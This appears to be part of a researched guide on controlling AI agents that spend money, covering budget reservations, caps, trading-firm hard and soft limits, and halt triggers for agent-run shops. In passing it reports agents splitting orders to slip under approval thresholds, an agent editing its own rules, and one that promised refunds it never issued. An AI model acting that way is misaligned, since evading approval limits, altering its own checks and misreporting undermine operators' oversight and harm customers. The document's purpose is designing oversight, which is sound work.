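| First order settles at $380 | $380 | $0 | $120 |

The check and the reservation must happen as a single step. Otherwise, the software could check the second request against the same $500 before reserving money for the first. In Wang's design, the software processes no other request until it has finished both. It also keeps the reservation after a signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send that payment.

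Card issuers already do much the same. When an operator approves an authorisation, Stripe deducts the amount from the operator's balance and holds it until the merchant collects it or the authorisation is cancelled or expires.

Retries can also cause double payments. If the connection drops during a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through and may try again. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research payment system that prevents this with an idempotency key, a unique label for each purchase. If a request arrives with a key the system has already processed, it returns the earlier result without charging again. The key does not help if the agent forgets the first purchase and starts a new one, because the new purchase gets a new key.

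### Dividing a budget among agents

Another solution is to give each sub-agent its own share of the budget. The Concordat library tracks budgets in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent hands work to a sub-agent, the library subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's budget. If a parent with $500 gives a sub-agent $200, the parent has $300 left, so the two can never spend the same money. If the parent's budget for any of the three resources is limited, the sub-agent's budget for that resource must be limited too.

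Sikaroudi reports a serious error in an early version, 0.0.3, which accepted negative amounts. A lead agent with $500 that "gave" a sub-agent −$200 would have ended up with $700, because subtracting a negative number adds to the total. The same version let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both errors. Bugs like these can defeat a cap enforced in code, so an operator should test the cap with zero, negative and very large amounts before trusting it with money.

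Concordat counts tokens and tool calls automatically, but it has no data on model prices, so the operator's own software has to report each dollar spent. If it doesn't, Concordat deducts nothing from the dollar budget.

Fixed shares can leave money idle. If the two sub-agents in the earlier example had $250 each, neither could make a $400 purchase, even if the other had nothing to buy. A shared budget with reservations would allow one such purchase, so it works better when purchases are irregular. Fixed shares are more suitable when sub-agents need protection from each other's mistakes. An operator can combine the two by giving each sub-agent its own limit and also counting its spending against the shared budget.

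Someone also has to decide the size of each share, and a model may do this poorly. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes experiments with two methods. In one, a model divided the budget among the tasks directly. In the other, the model only estimated how much each increase in spending would improve the quality of each task, and a conventional algorithm used those estimates to divide the budget. The second method came closer to the quality that an unlimited budget would have produced, and its advantage grew as budgets became tighter and projects harder. The experiments are early and involved work such as coding projects rather than running a shop.

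### Purchases that get past a cap

An agent can avoid a $500 approval threshold by splitting a $1,200 order into three of $400. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because smaller orders may look like a way to get the job done. The operator can catch this by applying the threshold to the total paid to one supplier over a week. The first $400 order would go through, but the second would bring the total to $800 and go to a person for approval.

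The agent could also spread the order over several suppliers. If each of five wholesalers has a weekly limit of $1,000, the agent can spend $5,000 a week, and adding a sixth raises that to $6,000. The payments company Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee to an agent's permissions.

**Renewals.** A $40 monthly subscription passes every check in the example shop, yet it costs $1,440 over the 36 months of the lease. AP2 can limit the number of repeat payments, for instance to 12 months' worth. A single-use card would block every payment after the first. But a declined card doesn't cancel the contract, and the shop may still owe the fee, so the subscription should be in the exposure ledger from the day the agent signs up.

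**Refunds.** If a refund automatically frees up room under a cap, an error in matching it can let the agent spend more than it should. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, a refund may appear against an unrelated purchase or against none at all. A refund in March for something bought in February could also raise March's limit. It is safer to leave refunds out of the available budget until someone has matched them to the original purchase, although the agent will have less to spend in the meantime.

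Card limits apply when the merchant requests approval, but the final charge comes later and can exceed the approved amount, for example when a restaurant adds a tip. Stripe doesn't check spending limits again for the final charge, which succeeds even if the operator has since frozen the card. Most final charges arrive within a day, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days.

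According to Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures*, a final charge can exceed the approved amount by up to 20% at bars and fast-food restaurants, and by up to 15% at hotels and for many online purchases. An operator that can afford at most $1,000 at a merchant with a 20% margin should set the limit at $833, because $833 × 1.2 is just under $1,000.

In one example from Stripe, a merchant gets approval for $75 and then charges $92. The operator can dispute the extra $17 but must submit the dispute within 110 days. Some merchants collect money after a decline or without asking for approval. According to Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, such charges can push a card's balance below zero. Loading a card with a fixed sum therefore does not guarantee that losses will stay within that sum.

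### Staying within budget and spending well

An agent can obey every cap and still waste money. Chen and colleagues tested this with 12 models and 80 payment tasks. In each task, the agent had a budget, bought data from simulated sellers and submitted an expense report. The payments used x402 and a real digital currency. Some sellers set traps, such as charging more than the listed price or asking the agent to pay again for something it had already bought.

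The best three models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Other models did much worse. Across all 12 models, agents paid 52 of the 108 repeat charges they encountered. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine of its repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine.

Sonnet 5.5's results are also the clearest evidence that budget discipline and good purchasing are separate skills. It passed all 27 tasks that tested working within a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. A cap would not have revealed the problem, because the bad payments were small enough to stay under it. In another part of the study, two models each spent their full $0.030 on three web searches for the same research question, but one scored 100 out of 100 and the other scored zero.

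An agent can pass the benchmark while spending more than one that fails, so a pass is not a simple measure of value for money. In one task with a budget of $0.024, Sonnet 5.5 failed because it paid $0.001 twice for the same document. Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Opus spent $0.022 in total and Sonnet only $0.013, though refusing a dishonest charge may still be the better habit.

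There are other reasons for caution. BlockRun employees wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that pay because it runs the gateway that all the models used. The budgets were tiny, often only a few cents, and each model attempted each task once. The results don't show how the same models would handle a $5,000 order or months of dealing with one supplier.

Simple checks could catch most of the losses. Repeat charges and charges above the listed price accounted for 112 of the 141 successful traps. Software can compare each charge with past receipts and the seller's listed price before it releases the money. A shop could apply the same two checks to its wholesalers' invoices.

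### When a cap interrupts a task

A common objection to caps is that they waste money by stopping work halfway. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen call usage limits a naïve fix for this reason, and note complaints from users who spent much of their allowance on answers the AI never finished. In a similar case from the Agent Money Benchmark's research tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought eight sets of data for $0.060, ran out of permitted turns and submitted no answer.

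In a shop, the loss can be larger. Suppose the agent pays a $900 deposit on $1,500 of shelving and has $500 left under its cap. It cannot pay the remaining $600, so the shop may lose its deposit and may still owe the carpenter the rest. Raising the cap by $100 would let the agent pay the balance. The operator should decide whether to raise it by comparing the $600 still to pay with the value of the finished shelves and the cost of breaking the contract. The $900 should not affect the decision, because it is spent either way.

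Better planning prevents much of this waste. If the software reserves the full $1,500 before the agent pays the deposit, it can refuse a job that the budget won't cover. A warning at 80% of the cap gives a person time to approve more money or tell the agent to finish what it has started. When a Concordat agent runs out of budget, the library leaves the conversation in a state the operator can resume later with more money.

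Some tasks will still cost more than expected. The operator can hold back a small completion allowance, perhaps 10% of the cap, for a person to release when finishing a task is worth more than it will cost. The agent should not be able to release the money itself, because that would effectively raise its cap.

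## Hard and soft limits in automated trading

Trading firms have the longest experience of limiting software that spends money, because their programs can lose a fortune before anyone notices a fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave an example when it adopted a rule on the subject. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and its owner takes two minutes to notice:

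1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Nobody can review orders at the speed of automated trading, so the limits have to be in code. Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK now require such limits, and after two large failures they published detailed accounts of which ones had worked. Both accounts focus on the difference between hard limits, which block an order, and soft limits, which give a warning that someone can override.

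### The US Market Access Rule

Most investors cannot send orders directly to an exchange, so they trade through a member firm, usually a broker. Before the rule, some brokers let customers' computers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name with no checks, which was called naked access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might learn of a trade only after it happened. The operator of an autonomous business is in a similar position with its agent.

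The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* ended naked access, in which customers' orders reached the market without passing through a broker's checks. The rule requires brokers to have controls that reject any order exceeding the credit threshold the broker has set for that customer, or the capital threshold it has set for its own trading. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size.

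Error checks catch some mistakes that a limit on order value would miss. In one of the SEC's examples, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so only comparing the entered price with the current market price would reveal the mistake.

The broker has to apply these checks before an order leaves its systems, and open orders count toward the limit along with completed trades. The SEC rejected a commenter's request to count only completed trades because exposure can build up too quickly. Under that proposal, orders could have gone out until completed trades had already broken the limit. A customer with a $1 million threshold, $400,000 of completed trades and $500,000 of open orders has $100,000 left for new orders, even if the open orders never trade. A broker may count open orders at less than their full value if a reliable model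 shows that few of them will trade.

The financial limits must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit, and the broker cannot rely on a customer's assurance that its controls are good. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### The European and British rules

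The EU's equivalent is Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6. It applies to firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a program decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the British text appears in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook. Four articles contain the main controls.

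| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately |
| 15 | Check price, value, volume and the number of messages before orders reach the exchange |
| 16 | Monitor its algorithmic trading in real time |
| 17 | Monitor market and credit risk after trades have gone through |

The "kill functionality" in Article 12 is narrower than a kill switch for a business agent. It cancels orders that have not yet traded, but completed trades still stand. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Without that record, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty program.

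Article 15 also requires the trading system to switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This manual restart is safer than Google Cloud's budget pause, which ends automatically when a new period begins. A firm may send an order that its limits have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. Its risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

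Article 16 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and someone who doesn't report to that trader to monitor it. Article 17 covers what the firm already holds. The regulation includes both because, according to its preamble, different types of risk need different types of control.

Recent reviews suggest that most firms have these controls but that some manage them poorly. In a review completed with national regulators in July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found that practices often varied and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more favourable. All ten firms in its sample had adequate limits, many of them enforced at the last internal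 server before the exchange, although some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them. The sample was small, and the FCA started from the firms' own assessments.

The FCA last changed the British text in October 2025, when it updated the article on annual self-assessment but not Articles 12, 15 or 16. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) notes that some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading software acts on, often with no human involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of those signals when they set their limits. It also expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. An operator that rents its agent from a developer likewise needs to be able to suspend the agent without the developer's consent.

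### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a program that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped the small orders once they added up to the original order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

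In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept buying and selling after each customer's order was complete. Knight traded 397 million shares while handling 212 small orders.

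Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had limits, but none of them stopped the orders:

- **Checks on incoming orders.** Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty program, but it had no adequate check on what came out.
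- **A price limit.** Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price. The cap did nothing about the number of orders, and it didn't apply to these 212 because they had arrived before the market opened.
- **A $2 million position limit.** The unwanted shares built up in an account with this limit, but no software enforced it.
- **A monitoring screen.** Senior staff saw the positions growing. The screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

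Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, including $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If the positions had grown evenly over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at $2 million could have prevented almost all of the loss.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the program was still trading. They first tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

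The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year by then. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided they complied, but the review didn't consider what would happen if this program failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's software had repeated correct orders too many times. At Citigroup's London trading arm, a trader entered the wrong order and then overrode the warnings. The trader wanted to sell a basket (a group of shares traded together) of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million in the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the basket came to $444 billion.

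The trader checked the total, but only in a box that took its price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the box showed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports that 65 of these were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and the trader overrode them all with one click. A final window gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

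| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended part of it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the remainder | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The values are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in all, including some from orders that the system later suspended. The trading program was spreading the sales over the day, which kept the total from being higher. The trader noticed a problem at 9:07 and cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

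The hard limits let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The value limit was $2 billion per stock, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.27 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, but the London desk had no basket limit. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled all 349 orders.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it for the next two years. Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts. A third team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

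The regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the error, the firm had cut the limit per share to $250 million, returned the price control to 5% and added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket. The basket limit is still about 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would pass it, and if that basket held 349 shares, the average order would be about $11 million, far below the limit per share. Stopping a smaller error of this kind could therefore still depend on someone heeding a warning.

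### What makes a limit hard

The FCA defines a hard block as a limit that individual traders cannot override. Under ESMA's stricter definition, a limit is not hard if the trading desk can override it, or if a trader can change it or avoid it by splitting an order into smaller ones. ESMA also expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to the limit. RTS 6 requires hard limits, while ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

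Whether a limit is hard depends on who is trying to pass it. In the example shop, software holds any payment above $500 until a person approves it. This limit is hard for the agent, which cannot release the payment, but soft for the person, who can release it with one click, as Citigroup's trader did. The $1,000 limit per payment is hard for both only if the person approving payments cannot change it.

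ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as entering the order again, before overriding a warning, so that they stop to think. A language model could re-enter the same wrong quantity with no effort, so it is better for ordinary code to compare the order with recent sales and send the warning to a person. Because a list of 711 warnings hid the number that mattered, that message should start with the total and the usual amount.

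At Citigroup, the hard limits stopped every order they covered, and the soft warnings stopped none. This comparison is partly unfair to soft limits, because regulators publish accounts of failures, which leave out the mistakes that traders corrected after a warning. Soft limits are also useful for orders that are unusual but may be right, such as a shop's large order before Christmas.

Hard limits can cause losses when they block only part of a transaction. In May 2018 a client moved 3,516,027 shares from another bank to Citigroup, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and bought 2,000,000 shares in time, but they did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the price fell back the next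 morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. In a shop run by an agent, a cap might allow the payment for a delivery of ice cream and then block the payment for the freezer. Software should approve or refuse such linked payments together.

A shop's software should also refuse an order when it cannot calculate the cost. Citigroup's system had a soft limit of $100 million on whole baskets, but without a price it could not work out the total. It displayed a message about the missing data, which the trader could override like any other message.

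### What a shop can copy from trading

The comparison works best for payments. The SEC requires an order to count against the limit as soon as it goes out, which has the same effect as reserving money before a purchase. The SEC allows orders that will probably never trade to count for less than their full value, but a shop has little reason to do the same, since a wholesaler will fill most of the orders it receives.

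Knight's failure shows why a shop should also compare what the agent buys with what it set out to buy. Suppose the agent needs 150 candles at $6 each, orders them for $900, and then gets stuck repeating the order. Each payment is below the $1,000 limit. The $3,000 weekly limit stops the fourth order, but by then the shop has spent $1,800 on candles it doesn't need. If the software records that the agent needs 150 candles and has already ordered 150, it can refuse the second order. ESMA asks trading firms for the same kind of check, with limits on the original order and on the running total of the smaller orders placed to fill it.

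Shops can also adapt the way trading firms identify unusual orders. Citigroup's system gave a warning when an order exceeded 30% of a share's average daily trading volume. A shop has no public figure of this kind, but it can use its own sales to estimate how long an order will last. A café that makes ten sales a day and uses two napkins for each would need 300 days to use the 6,000 napkins that Mona ordered in Stockholm. A limit of 60 days' supply would have caught that order even if the price was low. New shops have little sales history, so their first limits will be guesses that a person needs to revise.

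Citigroup's loosened price control also suggests that temporary increases to a cap should expire automatically. If the operator raises a cap for the Christmas season, the software should restore the old figure in January.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

Every order to an exchange is a message in a fixed format, with a price and a quantity that software can read. A shop's agent can also make promises in ordinary conversation, as the vending agent did when it promised $50,000 in store credit. The operator can require the agent to issue credit and sign contracts through tools with limits, but those tools cannot stop it from promising more in an email or phone call.

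A trading firm can use kill functionality to withdraw its open orders within seconds, but not to reverse completed trades. A shop can sometimes cancel an order before the supplier sends the goods, but a signed lease, like a completed trade, stays in force, and employees are owed wages for work they have done.

The larger difference is that a trading firm can usually get out of a completed trade, because shares have a current price and other traders are ready to deal. Knight and Citigroup both made very large trades by accident, but each lost only a small part of the amount traded.

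| Mistake | Amount | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $460 million | 7% |
| Citigroup's accidental sales | $1.4 billion | $48 million | 3% |
| Example shop's lease, with no early exit and no new tenant | $288,000 | $288,000 | 100% |

The shop's operator cannot know in advance how much of the rent it could avoid, because 36 months of rent on one particular shop has no current market price. Used fittings and slow-selling stock are also hard to value. A trading firm can set its limits well above the loss it can bear because it expects to recover most of the money, but a shop has to base its limits on the full amounts in its exposure ledger.

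Stopping also costs a shop more than it costs a trading firm. A trading firm that disconnects a faulty program stops adding to its positions, though it still has to manage the ones it holds, and RTS 6 requires it to plan for that. The example shop would keep paying about $263 a day in rent, plus wages, with no sales to cover them. Knight's lesson about disconnecting before looking for the fault therefore applies to the agent's power to buy and make promises, but the shop itself may be able to stay open under a caretaker.

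Trading firms also face outside pressure that a shop's operator does not. Exchanges set their own limits, regulators inspect the firms, and an American broker's chief executive has to certify the controls every year. The Market Access Rule and RTS 6 don't apply to an agent that buys candles for a shop. Even with this supervision, Citigroup's controls remained weak for years, although the PRA had repeatedly told the firm about the problem. A shop's operator has no outside inspector, so it has to arrange its own tests.

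Shops have more time than trading firms to review the commitments that could ruin them. Leases and employment contracts, for example, usually take days or weeks to agree. A shop's operator can therefore read every lease before anyone signs it, and can make that approval a hard limit for the agent, whereas a trading firm cannot have a person read every order. Small payments still need automatic limits, just as share orders do, because an agent that paid $40 every minute would spend $100,000 in less than 42 hours.

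## Halt triggers: what evidence should stop the business

A spending cap blocks a single payment but lets the agent carry on with everything else. When the agent is faulty or the whole business is losing money, the operator also needs halt triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that restrict or stop the agent once the business meets them. Knight Capital had no clear rule of this kind.

A trigger has four parts: a measure to watch, a threshold that sets the trigger off, a response, and a maximum delay before the response takes effect. "Stop the agent if its spending gets out of hand" leaves all four vague. A complete trigger would be "If the agent orders the same quantity of the same item three times in an hour, put it in close-only mode within one minute."

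### Graded responses

| Response | What changes | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person gets a message, and the agent carries on | A few minutes of someone's time |
| Approval for every payment | The agent still works, but a person releases each payment | Slower orders, and an approver who may stop reading |
| Close-only mode | The agent may complete or cancel existing business but start nothing new | Lost sales and late restocking |
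| Halt | The agent cannot act at all | No trade unless a caretaker takes over |

Some businesses use part of this scale continuously. At Andon Market, the operations team at Andon Labs still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

Weak evidence can justify a cheap response. Suppose an hour in close-only mode costs the example shop $50 in lost profit, while an agent stuck in a loop would spend $7,200 in the same hour. If *p* is the chance that the agent is stuck, restricting it is worthwhile when *p* × $7,200 is greater than (1 − *p*) × $50, which is true whenever *p* is above 0.7%. Closing the shop for good could leave the operator with years of rent and no sales, so it needs far stronger evidence.

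### Five kinds of trigger

The thresholds below are assumptions for the example shop.

| Kind | Measure | Threshold | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Cumulative loss | $55,000 | Halt, then close the business | One day |
| Behavioural | Identical orders in an hour | Three | Close-only mode | One minute |
| Legal notice | Letters from courts, regulators or lawyers | Any | Approval for every payment while a person reads the letter | Same working day |
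| Outside complaints | Unresolved complaints in a week | Five, or one report of injury | Alert, or a halt for an injury | One hour |
| Loss of contact | Time since a person last confirmed being in charge | 24 hours | Close-only mode | One minute |

**Behavioural triggers** can catch faults that never reach a spending cap. The two Steve-001 agents that kept handing each other a website update were not buying anything, so a cap on purchases would not have stopped them. A counter could have caught the loop early by alerting a person when the task changed hands a third time without progress. Stanciuc reports that Steve eventually changed its own rules to prevent a repeat. But agents that can rewrite their own rules might also weaken a trigger, so the triggers belong in software that the agents cannot edit.

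Triggers also fail if they exist only in the agent's memory. Luna wrote an employee handbook with rules on lateness, but the handbook disappeared from its memory and Luna didn't apply the rules for months, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Luna acted only after people at Andon Labs reminded it. By then one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports, and the shop had sometimes stayed closed for hours. An ordinary program could send an alert whenever nobody has opened the till within 30 minutes of opening time.

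**Legal notices** vary too much for one automatic response. The Andon Café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg. If the first contact from an inspector had triggered a halt, it would have closed a café that met the requirements. But an order to stop serving food should stop sales at once. A person has to read each letter to tell whether it is an inquiry or an order to stop, so official post should not go only to an inbox that the agent manages.

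**Outside complaints** can reveal problems that the agent's own records may not show. AP reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation by Andon Labs, an agent told customers it would issue refunds but never did. Its messages alone would have looked like good service. Customers therefore need a way to reach a person without going through the agent. Pranksters or competitors could abuse a trigger based on complaints, so the operator can count only complaints with an order number. A report of injury should reach a person even without an order number.

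**Loss of contact** matters because an agent may behave badly when nobody answers it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a period when the company's staff, who paid refunds by hand, did not respond while customers were asking for their money. After little more than half an hour, the chief executive agent was calling the delay an "apocalypse". It also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. The agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, now an old model, but the operator still has to decide what any agent may do while nobody is responding.

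A timer outside the agent can enforce that decision. In the example shop, a person confirms once a day that someone is in charge. If 24 hours pass without confirmation, the software puts the agent in close-only mode, and after 72 hours it halts the agent. A holiday or an illness could cause a false alarm, so a second person needs to be able to confirm. Whether that person may also order a stop is a separate decision.

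### What a delay costs

The operator can estimate the damage before a trigger takes effect:

Loss before a halt = spending rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) + commitments that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent gets stuck at midnight and places a $40 order every 20 seconds, which comes to $7,200 an hour. An employee notices at 5:30 in the morning, the operator takes 20 minutes to decide, and cutting off the agent's access takes another 10. By then, six hours have passed and the agent has spent $43,200. If it has also signed a $2,400 service contract that the shop cannot cancel, the loss is $45,600, minus any orders that suppliers agree to cancel.

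Detection takes up nearly all of this delay. A faster switch could save at most ten minutes, or $1,200, whereas a counter that detected the loop within a minute would save more than $39,000.

A $1,000 daily cap would allow 25 of the orders and refuse the next one, a little over eight minutes after the first. But the agent would still be stuck, so it could place orders on credit, and it could spend another $1,000 when the cap reset the next day. Repeated refusals should therefore be a trigger themselves. For instance, five refused payments in ten minutes could put the agent in close-only mode.

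The spending rate also determines whether the operator has time to investigate before the agent is restricted. If an agent is spending $120 a minute, the software has to restrict it before the operator investigates. A shop that loses $1,000 a week loses only about $36 in six hours, so the operator can take a day to check the figures before closing it.

### Loss limits and false stops

A loss limit is the cumulative loss at which the business must stop trading, however small each payment was. In the example shop, the operator holds back $45,000 of the $100,000 to pay for closing, which leaves $55,000 to cover losses.

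A profitable business can also reach its loss limit through a run of bad weeks. Closing it would then be a false stop. Let *m* be the average weekly profit, *s* the standard deviation (the typical size of the swings around that average) and *B* the cushion. The chance of ever reaching the limit is then about:

exp(−2*mB*/*s*²)

The formula follows from three steps:

1. To lose $20,000, the shop must first lose $10,000 and then lose another $10,000. If each week is independent of the others, both losses have the same chance, so the chance of losing $20,000 is that chance squared. The same reasoning works for any split, which means the chance must have the form exp(−*rB*) for some number *r*.
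2. A week with profit *X* changes the cushion from *B* to *B* + *X*. The chance before the week must equal the average of the possible chances after it, so the average of exp(−*rX*) must be 1.
3. If weekly profits follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, that average is exp(−*rm* + *r*²*s*²/2). Apart from the trivial case *r* = 0, it equals 1 only when *r* = 2*m*/*s*².

Suppose the example shop makes an average profit of $200 a week, with a standard deviation of $3,000. The table gives the shop's chance of a false stop. The last column gives the average time before the same limit would stop a shop that loses $1,000 a week.

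| Cushion | False stop, ever | False stop within 36 months | Time to stop the bad shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | 9% | 3% | 55 weeks |
| $35,000 | 21% | 14% | 35 weeks |
| $20,000 | 41% | 34% | 20 weeks |
| $15,000 | 51% | 45% | 15 weeks |

A tighter limit stops the bad shop sooner but also closes more good ones.

Setup costs can use up much of the cushion before the first sale. In the exposure ledger, the example shop spent $20,000 on stock and $20,000 on fittings and setup. If the fittings and setup count as losses toward the limit, $35,000 of the cushion remains. If the stock counts as well, only $15,000 remains, and the shop is more likely than not to reach the limit eventually, even though it is profitable on average.

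These figures assume that weekly profits are independent and normally distributed, that their average and spread never change, and that nobody adds or withdraws money. The average must also be positive, because a business that only breaks even or loses money will eventually reach any limit. Real shops have seasons, and one bad week often leads to another. This clustering makes a false stop more likely than the formula gives. Checking the total only once a week makes it slightly less likely.

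More data would not settle the matter quickly. After *n* weeks, the uncertainty in the measured average profit is about *s*/√*n*. Over the 156 weeks of the lease, that is $3,000/√156, or $240 a week, which exceeds the $200 profit the operator is trying to detect. The operator may therefore reach the end of the lease without knowing whether the shop was profitable on average. A loss limit works better when it reflects what the operator can afford to lose than when it is used to test whether the business is good. It should also leave the directors time to act before the company nears insolvency, when their legal duties change.

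Kathryn Kaminski and Andrew Lo's *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (2014) studies a similar problem in investing. It analyses rules that move money from a portfolio into a safer asset after a set loss and move it back later. If each period's return is independent of the last, such a rule lowers the average return of any portfolio that was expected to beat the safe asset. The rule can help when losses tend to follow losses, but it does harm when gains tend to follow them.

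An agent that has started repeating orders will probably keep doing so until someone intervenes, so stopping it early saves money. But a gift shop that does badly every January may recover in spring, and a limit that closes it in January would make the loss permanent. An investor who sells can buy back into the market within minutes, while a shop that has dismissed its staff and given up its lease cannot easily reopen. These are reasons to restrict a faulty agent quickly but to review the accounts before closing the business.

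### Would a loss limit have closed the café or the shop?

AP reported that within weeks of opening, the Andon Café had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, despite making over $5,700 in sales. A loss limit set at half the budget would have closed the café, largely because of one-time setup costs. Closing would not have recovered most of those costs, and they were little evidence of whether the café could make money selling coffee.

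The café's later results were better evidence. A business loses less by closing when its revenue is below the costs that closing would avoid, such as ingredients, model fees and, after any notice period, wages. Rent does not count while the lease requires the business to pay it even after closing. Tuutti found that model fees matched or exceeded revenue on some days in November, which left nothing for ingredients or staff. A trigger that stopped the business after four weeks of revenue below avoidable costs would have been much easier to defend than one based on the original budget.

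Andon Market's early losses are also hard to interpret. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) put them at $13,000 about two weeks after the opening. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales, a difference of $13,000. The reported loss therefore seems to have been calculated as if all the unsold candles and games were worthless. At about $13,000 every two weeks, the shop would have lost $55,000 within nine weeks.

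By August the balance had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,200, according to Ynetnews, a drop of $38,800 in five months. If both figures measure the same thing, losses after the first two weeks averaged roughly $1,300 a week. A $55,000 limit would not yet have triggered a halt.

But the balance may not include the rent. Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month for the premises, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Four months' rent and the first $15,000 of stock would come to $45,000, which is more than the whole drop even before wages. Either sales made up the difference, or other money paid some of the bills. An employee, Felix Johnson, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that rent and operations were covered for three years. The article wrongly describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic, so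 it is not a strong source on the shop's finances, but Johnson's account fits the figures.

If the balance leaves out the rent, five months of it would add $37,500 and bring the total loss to $76,300. The same $55,000 limit would have fired well before August. Whether the limit fires depends on what the operator counts as a loss, so the operator should write that definition into the trigger before the business opens.

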